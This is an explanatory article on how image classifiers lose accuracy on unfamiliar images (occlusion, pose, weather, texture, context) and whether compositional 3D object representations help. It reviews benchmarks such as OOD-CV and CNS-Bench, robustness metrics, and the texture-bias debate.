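# Robustness of image classifiers to unfamiliar images, and whether compositional 3D object representations improve it

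## Distribution shift, image classifiers and the measurement of robustness

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as bus, bicycle or dog. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled photographs. Researchers usually test them on other photographs from the same source and conditions, called in-distribution (ID) images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images show the same classes under different conditions, such as a bus in fog, seen from above, or half hidden behind a tree. A classifier is robust to the extent that it stays accurate on OOD images, but its accuracy often falls a long way. One proposed remedy is to give the network an explicit model of each class as an arrangement of parts in three dimensions, and to classify an image by matching its features to those parts. Judging this remedy requires some understanding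 of how an ordinary classifier processes an image and of what counts as a gain in robustness, which is not obvious.

### From pixels to a class label

A photograph of a bus, 224 pixels square, enters the network as about 150,000 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The first and largest part of the network, the backbone, passes these numbers through a stack of layers. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small learned filters over the output of the layer below, so early layers respond to edges and patches of colour and later ones to bigger patterns, perhaps a wheel or a row of windows.

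The backbone's output is a feature map: a coarse grid in which each cell holds a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes one region of the image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, adapted a well-known network, GoogLeNet, so that its grid had 14 by 14 cells and each vector had 1,024 entries. The next step is global average pooling, which *Network In Network* (2013) introduced. It averages each entry k over all 196 cells i:

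Fₖ = (1/196) Σᵢ fₖ(i)

One vector of 1,024 numbers now stands for the whole picture. The classification head, the last part of the network, multiplies each number by a learned weight for each class c and adds up the results, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

S(c) = Σₖ wₖ(c) Fₖ

P(c) = exp S(c) / Σ exp S(c′), with the sum over all classes c′

If there were only two classes, with scores of 4 for bus and 2 for lorry, the probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12. Such a network is a discriminative classifier, which maps an image directly to a class and does not model how a bus produces an image.

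Pooling discards where each feature was found. If the 196 cells were shuffled, their average would stay the same, and so would every class score, even with the wheels above the roof. Ignoring position is useful because a bus at the left edge of the frame should count as much as one at the right. But the head has no record of how the features fitted together. It also doesn't separate the object from its surroundings. As Zhou and colleagues pointed out, the class score is a sum of contributions from each cell, so the cells that cover road and sky contribute along with those that cover the bus.

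Some information about position survives global pooling. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed small photographs in one square of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to identify the square from its pooled output alone. The network was right every time. When they shuffled the order of the pooled entries, accuracy on a 7 by 7 grid dropped to about 21%, so the earlier layers must have encoded position in particular entries. This result concerns absolute position in the frame. A standard network retains the layout of an object's parts relative to one another only so far as single feature vectors, which can each cover a sizeable region, happen to capture it.

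### Distribution shift and nuisance factors

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines test data as in-distribution (ID) when P(X, Y), the joint probability of an image X and a label Y, is the same in training and testing, and as out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs. Standard training minimises the average error on the training sample. With enough data, this also gives a low error on new ID images, but it does not guarantee a low error on OOD images.

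The shift that matters for robustness is covariate shift, in which the images change and the meaning of the labels does not:

P_train(X) ≠ P_test(X), while P_train(Y | X) = P_test(Y | X)

Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose training photographs show dogs on grass, and which then meets a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. It is still a dog, and the right answer is still on the list. (At the extreme the definition strains: once a tree hides nearly the whole bus, nobody could name the class from the image.)

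The term OOD (out-of-distribution) is also used for a separate problem, detecting unknown classes. If a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is shown a fox, none of its possible answers is correct, but its softmax probabilities still add up to one and one class still ranks highest. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines OOD detection as recognising such cases and declining to answer, whereas robustness to covariate shift requires the model to answer correctly.

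An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes using the model itself to produce a wrong label. Yang and colleagues correctly classify these perturbations as a form of covariate shift, but they differ from shifts such as fog because they are designed to fool a particular network, and a classifier's resistance to one is a poor guide to its resistance to the other. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 classifiers across 213 test conditions. Robustness to adversarial attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with robustness on a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, although it did correlate with steadier predictions across neighbouring video frames.

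A nuisance factor is a property that changes the image but not the class. The usual nuisance factors are pose (the 3D orientation of the object relative to the camera), texture, context, weather and occlusion. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) expresses the same idea by separating semantic attributes, which determine the category, from covariate attributes, which are free to vary. Whether an attribute is semantic or covariate depends on the list of classes. For example, colour is a nuisance factor when the classes are bus and bicycle, but much less so when they are ripe and unripe tomato.

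Researchers produce covariate shifts in two ways. They can alter existing images by adding noise, blur or simulated snow, which gives a synthetic shift. Or they can collect unaltered photographs that differ from the training set, which gives a real-world shift, or what Taori and colleagues call a "natural" one. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and let researchers control one factor at a time, but robustness to them is a poor predictor of robustness to real shifts. In the same set of models, the correlation between robustness to image corruptions and robustness on the new photographs was only 0.24. One model trained on images with altered colour saturation lost 1 point of accuracy when the saturation was changed at test time, while an ordinary model lost 12. On a test of video frames, however, the first model lost 18 points and the ordinary model 19, so the training had done little for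 robustness beyond changes in saturation.

### Comparing feature vectors

Classifiers that match an image to stored parts need a way to decide whether two feature vectors describe the same thing. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the vectors and ignores their length:

cos(f, c) = f·c / (‖f‖ ‖c‖)

Here f·c is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If all vectors are first scaled to length one, the denominator is 1 and the similarity equals the dot product.

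The von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution turns this similarity into a probability. It is the bell curve's counterpart for directions, peaking at a mean direction c and falling off evenly on all sides.

P(f | c) = Z(κ) exp(κ f·c)

κ sets how tightly the distribution clusters around c, and Z(κ) makes the total probability one. At κ = 0, all directions are equally likely. At κ = 10, a feature with similarity 0.9 to c is about 55 times as probable as one with similarity 0.5. *NOVUM* (Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a 3D-structured classifier, uses one fixed κ throughout. Z(κ) is then the same for every comparison, so the most probable match is the one with the largest dot product.

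None of this helps unless the backbone gives wheels similar vectors wherever they occur, and gives other things different ones. Contrastive learning trains it to do so, by pulling matching features together and pushing non-matching features apart. For a feature f, its correct partner c⁺ and a set of wrong candidates c⁻, a common form of the loss is

L = −log [ exp(κ f·c⁺) / ( exp(κ f·c⁺) + Σ exp(κ f·c⁻) ) ]

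The fraction has the same form as the softmax above. It is the probability that f came from the vMF distribution around c⁺ rather than one around a wrong candidate, if all were equally likely beforehand. Suppose κ is 10 and the similarity to the correct partner is 0.9. If the only wrong candidate has similarity 0.5, the loss is about 0.02 and there is little left to learn. If it has similarity 0.85, the loss is about 0.47, and training adjusts the backbone to separate the correct partner from the wrong candidate. The choice of wrong candidates therefore determines which distinctions the backbone learns, and part-based and 3D classifiers differ considerably in that choice.

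### Measuring robustness

The simplest measure is OOD accuracy, the share of OOD images that a model classifies correctly. Another is the ID-OOD gap, the number of percentage points by which accuracy drops from the ID test set to the OOD test set. The two measures can rank models differently. Taori and colleagues imagine one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second has slightly higher OOD accuracy, but its gap is 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

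Robustness is hard to measure separately because classifiers that do better on familiar images tend to do better on unfamiliar ones too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to transformers, and plotted out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy. On many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on one line when both axes used a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%. Changing the architecture, training set size or training duration moved a model along the line but hardly ever off it.

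Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues proposed, is the distance above that line:

ρ = acc_OOD − β(acc_ID)

The baseline β predicts a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. It is based on a straight line fitted to the accuracies of 78 standard models, with each accuracy x first converted to its logit, ln(x / (1 − x)). The line's prediction is then converted back to an accuracy. A model with ρ = 0 has exactly the OOD accuracy that β predicts.

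Two ImageNet models, VGG-19 (in a version with batch normalisation) and the later, deeper ResNet-152, illustrate the measure. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure behind its test set as closely as they could and gathered 10,000 new images, now known as ImageNetV2. Accuracy still dropped by 11 to 14 points. On ordinary percentages, the models they tested, including these two, lay close to the line acc_new = 1.11 × acc_old − 20.2.

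| | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (ID) | 74.2% | 78.3% |
| ImageNetV2 accuracy (OOD) | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| ID-OOD gap, in points | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| OOD accuracy predicted by the straight line | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| Effective robustness in Taori and colleagues' logit fit, in points | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Both networks have near-zero effective robustness, though ResNet-152 is the better classifier. It gains 5.1 points of OOD accuracy, and its gap is a point smaller, but the line predicts a gain of 4.6 points from its better ImageNet score alone. The remaining half point is within the sampling error of about one point on each OOD accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025) similarly found that larger networks lost less accuracy as nuisances grew stronger, but that their higher ID accuracy explained the advantage.

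Some researchers measure robustness by the ratio in the fourth row of the table, but this ratio can disagree with the distance from the fitted baseline. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) calls the ratio "effective robustness", while noting that this clashes with the older definition. The ratio favours ResNet-152, although the models are almost the same distance from the baseline. In Ponnock's experiments, longer training raised the ratio but lowered the distance from the baseline.

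A method can raise effective robustness, ρ, while making a model worse on both test sets, so Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy the method produces. Effective robustness also depends on a linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy, which some shifts lack. On tumour images from a hospital absent from the training data, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracy ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with nuisance features can even make the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy negative.

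When models have different training data, the choice of ID test set can change which ones appear more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set, and the ImageNet models did when a YFCC test set was used instead. This happened because each group scored lower on the test set that didn't match its training data, which lowered the OOD accuracy predicted for it. Shi and colleagues recommend predicting OOD accuracy from both ID test sets at once, which removed most of the apparent differences. This matters when comparing small specialised classifiers with the very large pretrained models that depart from the usual line.

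The choice of baseline does not matter when two models have the same ID accuracy. β then gives the same prediction for both, so the difference in their OOD accuracy is the difference in their effective robustness. A new kind of classifier that equals a standard one on familiar images and beats it on unfamiliar ones therefore has greater effective robustness, even when there are too few models to fit a curve.

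### Why parts and 3D shape might help

Jesslen and colleagues claim that their network has competitive ID accuracy and much better OOD accuracy because it uses a compositional 3D representation of each class. Experiments have to determine whether such representations improve robustness, and whether any improvement comes from the parts, the 3D shape or some other feature of the training. The reasons to expect an improvement come largely from the study of human vision, which copes with unfamiliar conditions far better than image classifiers do. Taori and colleagues note that people do about as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original ImageNet test.

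In 1987 the psychologist Irving Biederman proposed that the human visual system breaks an object down into a few simple volumes, such as bricks, cylinders and cones, and recognises the object from these volumes and their arrangement. He called the volumes geons. A curved cylinder on the side of a larger one makes a mug, while the same cylinder across the top makes a bucket. The edges of a geon keep certain properties, such as being straight or parallel, from almost any angle, so recognition should survive a change of viewpoint. It should also survive occlusion, as long as a few geons remain visible. A classifier that pools its features has no explicit way to tell the mug from the bucket by how their parts are arranged.

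In view-based theories, the brain stores a number of views of each object and generalises between them, so people don't need a 3D model. In the early 1990s Heinrich Bülthoff and Shimon Edelman taught people to recognise unfamiliar objects resembling bent wire from only a few angles. They made more errors as the test views moved away from the learned ones. Biederman and his supporters replied that bent wires lack distinctive parts and so make a poor test of a theory about parts. If stored views are enough, more varied training images might improve an image classifier's robustness as much as any built-in geometry.

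A third line of thought concerns the process of recognition, which Alan Yuille and Daniel Kersten argued in 2006 is analysis by synthesis. In this account, quick cues in the image suggest what might be there, and an internal model of how objects produce images tests each suggestion against what the eye receives. Such a system has to account for the image, so it can attribute the patch of leaves in front of the bus to something other than the bus, whereas a pooled average mixes the two. Yuille also co-authored *NOVUM*, which applies the idea to neural features. It treats the image as an object plus background, and the object as many local elements that the network matches independently, so a few recognisable parts can be enough to identify a half-hidden object or a bicycle under water.

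## How standard classifiers fail when images change

Jesslen and colleagues trained four standard networks on PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs of 12 classes of rigid objects, such as buses, chairs and bottles, labelled with each object's pose. All four classified new photographs from the same collection with at least 99.3% accuracy. When cut-out pictures covered most of each object, the best network's accuracy was 51%. Other changes to the images reduce accuracy less, and a few barely reduce it.

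Of the four classifiers, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and represents each square as a vector. In each layer, it updates each vector with a weighted mix of the vectors for other squares. ViT-B/16 can mix vectors from the whole image, while Swin-T mixes only those within a local window.

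### Corruption

Corruption is damage to the image itself, such as blur, noise or heavy compression. The usual test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of it to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five strengths. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, use it alongside ObjectNet, a separately collected set of real photographs that varies conditions in a controlled way. The corrupted version of PASCAL3D+ applies 12 kinds of corruption at the fourth of the five strengths. Some of Jesslen and colleagues' results are:

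| Corruption | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Brightness | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| JPEG compression | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Simulated fog | 93.9% | 90.5% |
| Simulated snow | 84.4% | 91.2% |
| Defocus blur | 67.6% | 64.5% |
| Elastic transform | 46.4% | 84.8% |
| Glass blur | 41.4% | 78.1% |
| Average of all 12 | 78.7% | 87.6% |

ResNet-50's results vary widely around its average. A change in brightness lowers its accuracy by about one point, while glass blur, which swaps neighbouring pixels, and the elastic transform, which stretches and squeezes small regions, each lower it by more than 50. This is probably because both break up fine outlines, which the network's early filters respond to, whereas brightening a picture leaves its edges in place. ViT-B/16 loses only about 21 points on glass blur and 15 on the elastic transform, and it does worst on defocus blur.

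### Occlusion

The occluded version of PASCAL3D+ pastes cut-out animals, plants and people over both the object and the background, at three levels.

| Share of the object covered | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| 20–40% | 93.8% | 93.6% | 95.3% | 94.7% |
| 40–60% | 77.8% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| 60–80% | 45.2% | 46.2% | 50.9% | 49.4% |

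ResNet-50's accuracy falls more sharply at each level, by about 6 points at the first, a further 16 at the second and a further 33 at the third. It's unclear how many of the third-level images a person could classify correctly, so 100% may not be a fair target there.

Pooling helps explain the pattern. Every cell adds to the class scores, so an occluder lowers the score of the correct class and can also raise the scores of others. Suppose the cells on a bus contribute 4 to the score for bus, and the runner-up, chair, has a score of 1. If a pasted dog covers 70% of the bus, the bus's contribution falls to about 1.2. Since dog isn't one of the 12 classes, the dog's cells raise the scores of whichever classes share some of its features. If they add 0.5 to chair, its score rises to 1.5 and the network predicts chair. The head cannot leave the dog's cells out of the sum. ViT-B/16 combines its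 squares through learned weights instead of a plain average, which could in principle let it give the dog little or no weight, but it lost nearly as much accuracy as the others.

### Pose, shape, texture, context and weather in real photographs

Pasting cut-outs or blurring pixels cannot produce an unusual viewpoint, so Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) collected real photographs of 10 of the PASCAL3D+ classes for *OOD-CV*. They searched the web for combinations such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman" and kept only pictures that were unusual in a single respect. Three annotators then removed training photographs that looked too much like the test images. For pose and shape, the team also split PASCAL3D+ itself so that the viewing angles and object shapes (builds unusual for the class) in the test set never occur in training.

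In *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) enlarged the test set to 13,762 OOD images and added occlusion by pasting cut-outs over 40–60% of the object. Both teams took networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained them further on the benchmark's own photographs, and cropped each picture around the object. The table also includes two of the networks that Jesslen and colleagues trained and tested on OOD-CV.

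| Nuisance | ResNet-50, OOD-CV | ResNet-50, OOD-CV-v2 | ResNet-50, Jesslen and colleagues | Swin-T, Jesslen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ID) | 85.2% | 83.9% | – | – |
| Shape | 73.2% | 68.7% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Pose | 73.8% | 76.1% | 61.2% | 71.4% |
| Texture | 76.2% | 67.6% | 48.3% | 61.4% |
| Context | 78.7% | 65.1% | 45.1% | 63.0% |
| Weather | 69.2% | 71.5% | 47.3% | 59.6% |
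| Occlusion | – | 58.5% | – | – |

Every nuisance lowers accuracy, but their ranking differs between the two versions of the benchmark. In the first, weather lowers accuracy the most (16 points) and context the least (6.5). In the second, occlusion lowers it the most (25 points), followed by context (19), while pose lowers it by only 8. Both sets of results come from a ResNet-50, so most of the difference probably comes from the photographs. The second version has many more of them, some from Chinese-language searches on Baidu. In 2021 Zhao and colleagues took the small loss on context as a sign that classifiers make little use of surroundings. The larger test set does not support that conclusion, and any ranking of nuisances partly reflects the set of pictures used.

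The ResNet-50 baseline differs even more between papers. Its average over the five original nuisances is 74.2% in the OOD-CV paper and 51.4% in tests by Jesslen and colleagues. Jesslen and colleagues give no reason for the gap, though some of it may arise because their networks had to predict pose as well as class. They compare their own 3D-structured classifier, which scores 85.2%, with the lower figure, so the size of its advantage depends heavily on which ResNet-50 score is the right comparison.

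Different nuisances cause different problems inside the network. An unfamiliar pose causes trouble because the network has not seen the object from that angle in training. A network whose training photographs show buses from the front and side learns weights for windscreens, headlights and rows of windows. From above, those features shrink or vanish and a roof takes their place. Nothing in the network links the roof to the windows, as a 3D model of a bus would. An unusual shape causes similar trouble, since the familiar features may be missing or distorted. A new texture or context leaves the object's geometry alone but changes the features in many of the cells. Weather combines several of these changes. Snow covers surfaces, alters the background and can hide parts of the object, and thick fog can hide nearly all of it.

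This may be why simulated weather is a milder test than real weather. Jesslen and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 84% under digital snow and 94% under digital fog on PASCAL3D+, but 47% on OOD-CV's real weather photographs. The comparison is rough because the training sets differ, but it fits the weak correlation that Taori and colleagues found between robustness to synthetic shifts and robustness to real ones.

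Two nuisances at once reduce accuracy more than their separate effects would suggest. In the first version of OOD-CV, ResNet-50 lost 11.4 points on images with an unfamiliar pose and 6.5 on images with an unfamiliar context, about 18 in total, but it lost 24.5 on photographs with both. Bad weather combined with an unfamiliar pose lowered accuracy to 49.8%, and in the second version, occlusion combined with an unusual shape lowered it to 36.7%. Real scenes don't change one factor at a time, so the single-nuisance figures probably understate the problem.

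### Increasing the strength of a shift

OOD-CV gives one accuracy for snow, whether the picture shows a dusting on the road or a half-buried car. *CNS-Bench* instead generates images in which the same nuisance grows by degrees. It uses Stable Diffusion, a model that produces a picture by removing noise in many steps under the guidance of a text description. For each combination of class and nuisance, Dünkel and his co-authors trained a small set of additional weights, known as a LoRA adapter, that pushes the picture towards, say, heavy snow. The adapter enters the model with an adjustable strength s:

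θ* = θ + s θ_LoRA

At s = 0 the picture is unchanged, and larger values add more snow. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of the steps, when the picture's layout forms, so the object keeps roughly the same shape and position throughout. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 nuisances, of which six are weather or airborne dust and the rest are artistic styles such as cartoon or pencil sketch. An automatic filter removes pictures that no longer show the right class. In a check of 300 of the remaining images, people judged that 1% did not show the right class.

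Averaged over all the nuisances, ResNet-50's accuracy falls slowly at first, from 91% at s = 0 to 89% at s = 1, and then faster, to 80% at s = 2 and 72% at s = 2.5. The benchmark also records each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which the classifier gives a wrong answer. Failures accumulate gradually under snow, but many occur together at around s = 1.5 under the cartoon style. The suggested explanation is that the network switches its answer to "comic book", one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If so, the test counts that answer as an error even though it correctly describes the picture's style.

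The ranking of classifiers can change with the strength of the shift. When images are shifted towards a painting style, for example, an ordinary ViT does better than the other classifiers at low strength and worse at high strength. If the test had used a single strength, which model came out best would have depended on the strength chosen.

Dünkel and his co-authors trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training photographs and tested it on both generated and real images of weather. Accuracy on the generated images stayed near 95% up to s = 1.5 and began to fall at s = 2. Fog reduced it most, but it remained above the accuracy on OOD-CV's real photographs. They suspect that the real photographs are also harder for reasons besides weather, such as small size, noise and poor image quality. If they are right, some of the accuracy loss attributed to weather in OOD-CV has other causes.

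Data from *CNS-Bench* suggest a second explanation. In a user study, people could clearly identify the nuisance in 24% of the images at strength s = 1, 49% at s = 1.5 and 76% at s = 2. Accuracy therefore stays flat over a range of strengths at which half or more of the images hardly show the nuisance. The filter may also make the test easier. On a hand-labelled sample, it discarded about 12% of the images that still showed the right class, and these are likely to be among the harder ones. OOD-CV probably exaggerates the effect of weather and *CNS-Bench* probably understates it, but comparing them can't show by how much.

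### Shortcuts and surroundings

Shortcuts can explain several of these failures. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training photographs but not elsewhere. Training rewards any feature that predicts the label in those photographs, whether or not it belongs to the object, and Jesslen and colleagues cite evidence that networks tend to favour simple shortcuts.

A small example shows why training doesn't remove a classifier's reliance on backgrounds. Suppose a classifier has to separate boats from cars, and nearly all the boats in the training set are on water. A boat's own features give a score of 2 for boat and 0 for car, so the probability of boat is 0.88. If water adds 3 to the score for boat, the probability rises to 0.993, and the training loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, falls from 0.13 to 0.007. Training therefore makes the network rely on water. By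 the same process, roads come to add 3 to the score for car. A boat on a trailer in the street then scores 2 for boat and 3 for car, and the network classifies it as a car with a probability of 0.73. This error doesn't come from a fault in the training, since water did help to identify boats in the training set.

The evidence for reliance on context is strongest when the network receives the whole scene. On OOD-CV, Faster R-CNN, which has to find objects in a full picture as well as name them, dropped from 72.6 to 35.6 on the standard detection score when the context was unusual. It lost 37 points, while the classifier, which received only the crop around the object, lost 6.5. Detection is a harder task, so cropping may not explain the whole difference, but the comparison suggests that benchmarks with tight crops underestimate how much networks rely on context.

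The probability of 0.73 in the example also shows that a classifier's confidence can be misleading. Many systems accept an answer automatically when its highest softmax probability is large enough. Shin and Kim measured how well this probability separates right answers from wrong ones. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5. One ViT-B/16 scored 0.88 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and an average of 0.85 across ImageNet-C and two sets of unusual real images. EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, averaged 0.83 under shift. The probability is still useful, but a fair number of errors come with high confidence.

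Shin and Kim trace part of the weakness to the way the head reduces a feature vector to one number, the highest probability. ViT-B/16's final vector has 768 entries. At any point, small changes along 767 independent directions leave the highest probability almost unchanged, so an image can have very unusual features and still get a confident answer. They added a check on whether the features are typical of the predicted class, but it raised the average under shift by less than 0.01 for both networks, so most of the confident errors remain hard to detect.

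### The dispute over texture bias

The best-known candidate for a shortcut is texture. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to create images with the shape of one class and the texture of a second. People mostly named the class that matched the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly predicted the one that matched the texture. The result seemed to explain why networks fail on sketches or repainted objects, and it led many researchers to look for training methods that make networks rely on shape.

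In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that reading. They point out that the style transfer copied colours and fragments of outline along with the texture. It also spread the texture across the background, where a network that pools over the whole image would pick up more of it. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each class's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape. More fundamentally, a choice between two conflicting cues shows which is stronger in that picture, but a network might depend on the other one in ordinary photographs.

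Their own experiment weakens one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. They showed 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories to 20 people, each for a fifth of a second, and gave the networks the same images. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table shows the share of original accuracy that the people and each network kept. The two ResNet-50s differ only in their training, and CLIP ViT is a transformer that learned from images paired with captions.

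| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape lowers accuracy by far the most. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in preference for texture and mainly rely on the shapes of small parts. Better training reduces this reliance considerably, although some convolutional networks with modern training, such as EfficientNet, kept only 24% of their accuracy on the finer grid.

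The experiment improves on a forced choice, but the comparison between columns is less reliable than it appears. By the team's own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have produced a bigger loss. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. In addition, some modern training methods cut up or blank out parts of images, which may have prepared networks trained this way for this test.

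Comparisons within a column avoid the first problem, because everyone received the same images. With texture reduced, the basic ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2%. So the network depends on texture more than people do, and it depends on local shape much more still. Texture is therefore one of several cues that an ordinary ResNet-50 relies on too heavily, and probably not the main one. This is a weaker claim than either title suggests.

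Results on OOD-CV also suggest that classifiers do not rely mostly on texture, since unfamiliar textures did not harm ResNet-50 far more than unfamiliar shapes. It lost 9 points to texture and 12 to shape in the first version of the benchmark, and 16 and 15 in the second. The corruption results fit too, because the corruptions that hurt ResNet-50 most, glass blur and the elastic transform, distort small outlines. But reliance on texture also depends on the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on aerial photographs, in which fields and housing differ mainly in their surface patterns, the networks did depend strongly on texture.

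The first column, for pictures cut into nine pieces and shuffled, bears on the case for models that represent how an object's parts are arranged. Shuffling destroys the object's layout, but the basic ResNet-50 still kept 83% of its accuracy, as one might expect of a network that pools its features. People kept 97%, so recognising an object from jumbled pieces is not a defect in itself. The difference between people and the network grows when the pieces become small.

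### Augmentation and architecture

An obvious remedy is data augmentation, which alters the training photographs to make them more varied. Zhao and colleagues tried style transfer, adversarial training (on images perturbed to mislead the classifier) and AugMix, which blends each photograph with several distorted copies of itself. AugMix did best, raising ResNet-50's accuracy by about 6 points on both texture and weather and by 4 on context, but accuracy on shape and pose fell very slightly. The model's average accuracy over the five nuisances rose by 3 points, to 77.2%, and its in-distribution accuracy rose by 2.4 points.

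Zhao and colleagues got smaller gains on the larger test set. The best method, PixMix, blends photographs with unrelated patterned pictures. It added 1.3 points to OOD accuracy, averaged over six nuisances, and 1.4 points to ID accuracy. These gains are about equal, so there is little sign that PixMix improved robustness beyond the general gain in accuracy. It makes sense that the gains differ between nuisances, because these methods change colours and surfaces but can't produce a view of the other side of a car. Both papers conclude that augmentation helps only marginally against real shifts.

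The teams also report no significant difference between convolutional networks and transformers. Each replaced ResNet-50 with a Swin-T of similar size and repeated the runs five times. The transformer did slightly better on familiar images, but the performance of both networks dropped by about the same amount on unfamiliar ones.

Other comparisons give mixed results. In Jesslen and colleagues' tests, Swin-T beat ResNet-50 by 13 points on OOD-CV, but the two were level on occlusion and corruption. *CNS-Bench* compared several designs of roughly similar size, dividing each one's loss of accuracy by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, on the same images, so lower scores are better. VMamba, which processes the image squares as a sequence, scored 0.57, ConvNeXt 0.69 and ResNet-152 0.79. The two transformers, ViT and DeiT3, scored 0.93 and 0.61 despite having nearly the same architecture. They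 differ mainly in training recipe, which mattered more than the difference between most of the architectures. After a correction for ID accuracy, ConvNeXt moved ahead of DeiT3. The safest reading is that transformers as a family have no reliable advantage, and that one network's results are weak evidence about its family.

### The winning entry in the OOD-CV challenge

The 2022 OOD-CV Challenge tested how much such methods could achieve together. It barred outside training data and ranked entries by their average accuracy on held-out OOD images. It also disqualified any classifier that scored above 91.1% on familiar images, so that entrants could not win with a classifier that was simply better at everything. Effective robustness is likewise meant to separate robustness from general gains in accuracy.

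*1st Place Solution for ECCV 2022 OOD-CV Challenge Image Classification Track* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning entry, which started from SwinV2-B, a larger transformer than Swin-T. SwinV2-B was pretrained on ImageNet, as were the organisers' own baselines. The team used a separate network to cut objects out of the training photographs, then distorted and recoloured the cut-outs and pasted them onto unrelated backgrounds so that context would no longer predict the class. They also pasted unrelated objects over the ones to be recognised, to imitate occlusion, and added simulated rain, snow, fog and sunshine.

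The second stage trained the network on the test images themselves, without their labels:

1. The trained network gives every test image a provisional label, and some of these labels are wrong.
2. Two copies of the network train on the provisional labels. Images on which a copy has a low loss are more likely to have correct labels, and the method trusts a label if its estimated chance of being correct is above 0.8.
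3. The copies refine the trusted labels and replace the others with new guesses, which they make from lightly altered versions of each image. They then train on heavily altered versions.
4. Every three passes through the data, the method produces a fresh set of provisional labels, so that early mistakes don't become permanent.

Guo and colleagues report what each step added in the first phase of the competition:

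| | ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B alone | 90.9% | 89.2% |
| With two standard augmentations | 90.9% | 90.1% |
| With copy-paste and simulated weather | 90.8% | 91.2% |
| With training on the test images | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| With ten crops of each test image | 87.1% | 94.8% |

The final phase used a different test set, on which the best single model scored 86.3% and a combination of four models scored 87.0%. That is the strongest result without 3D structure under the competition's data rules, but it isn't clear how much the method contributed. In the first phase, the unaided SwinV2-B was already within two points of its accuracy on familiar images, and it has no score for the final phase.

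Training on the test images brought the largest single gain, about 3 points. But it requires a collection of images from the new conditions before the classifier gives its final answers, so those conditions are no longer entirely unfamiliar. A robot that encounters fog for the first time has no such collection. Training on the test images also lowered ID accuracy by nearly 4 points in the first phase, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the larger number of OOD images in the test set. The full system, with four models and ten crops, needs 880 billion operations per image, 40 times as many as a single model.

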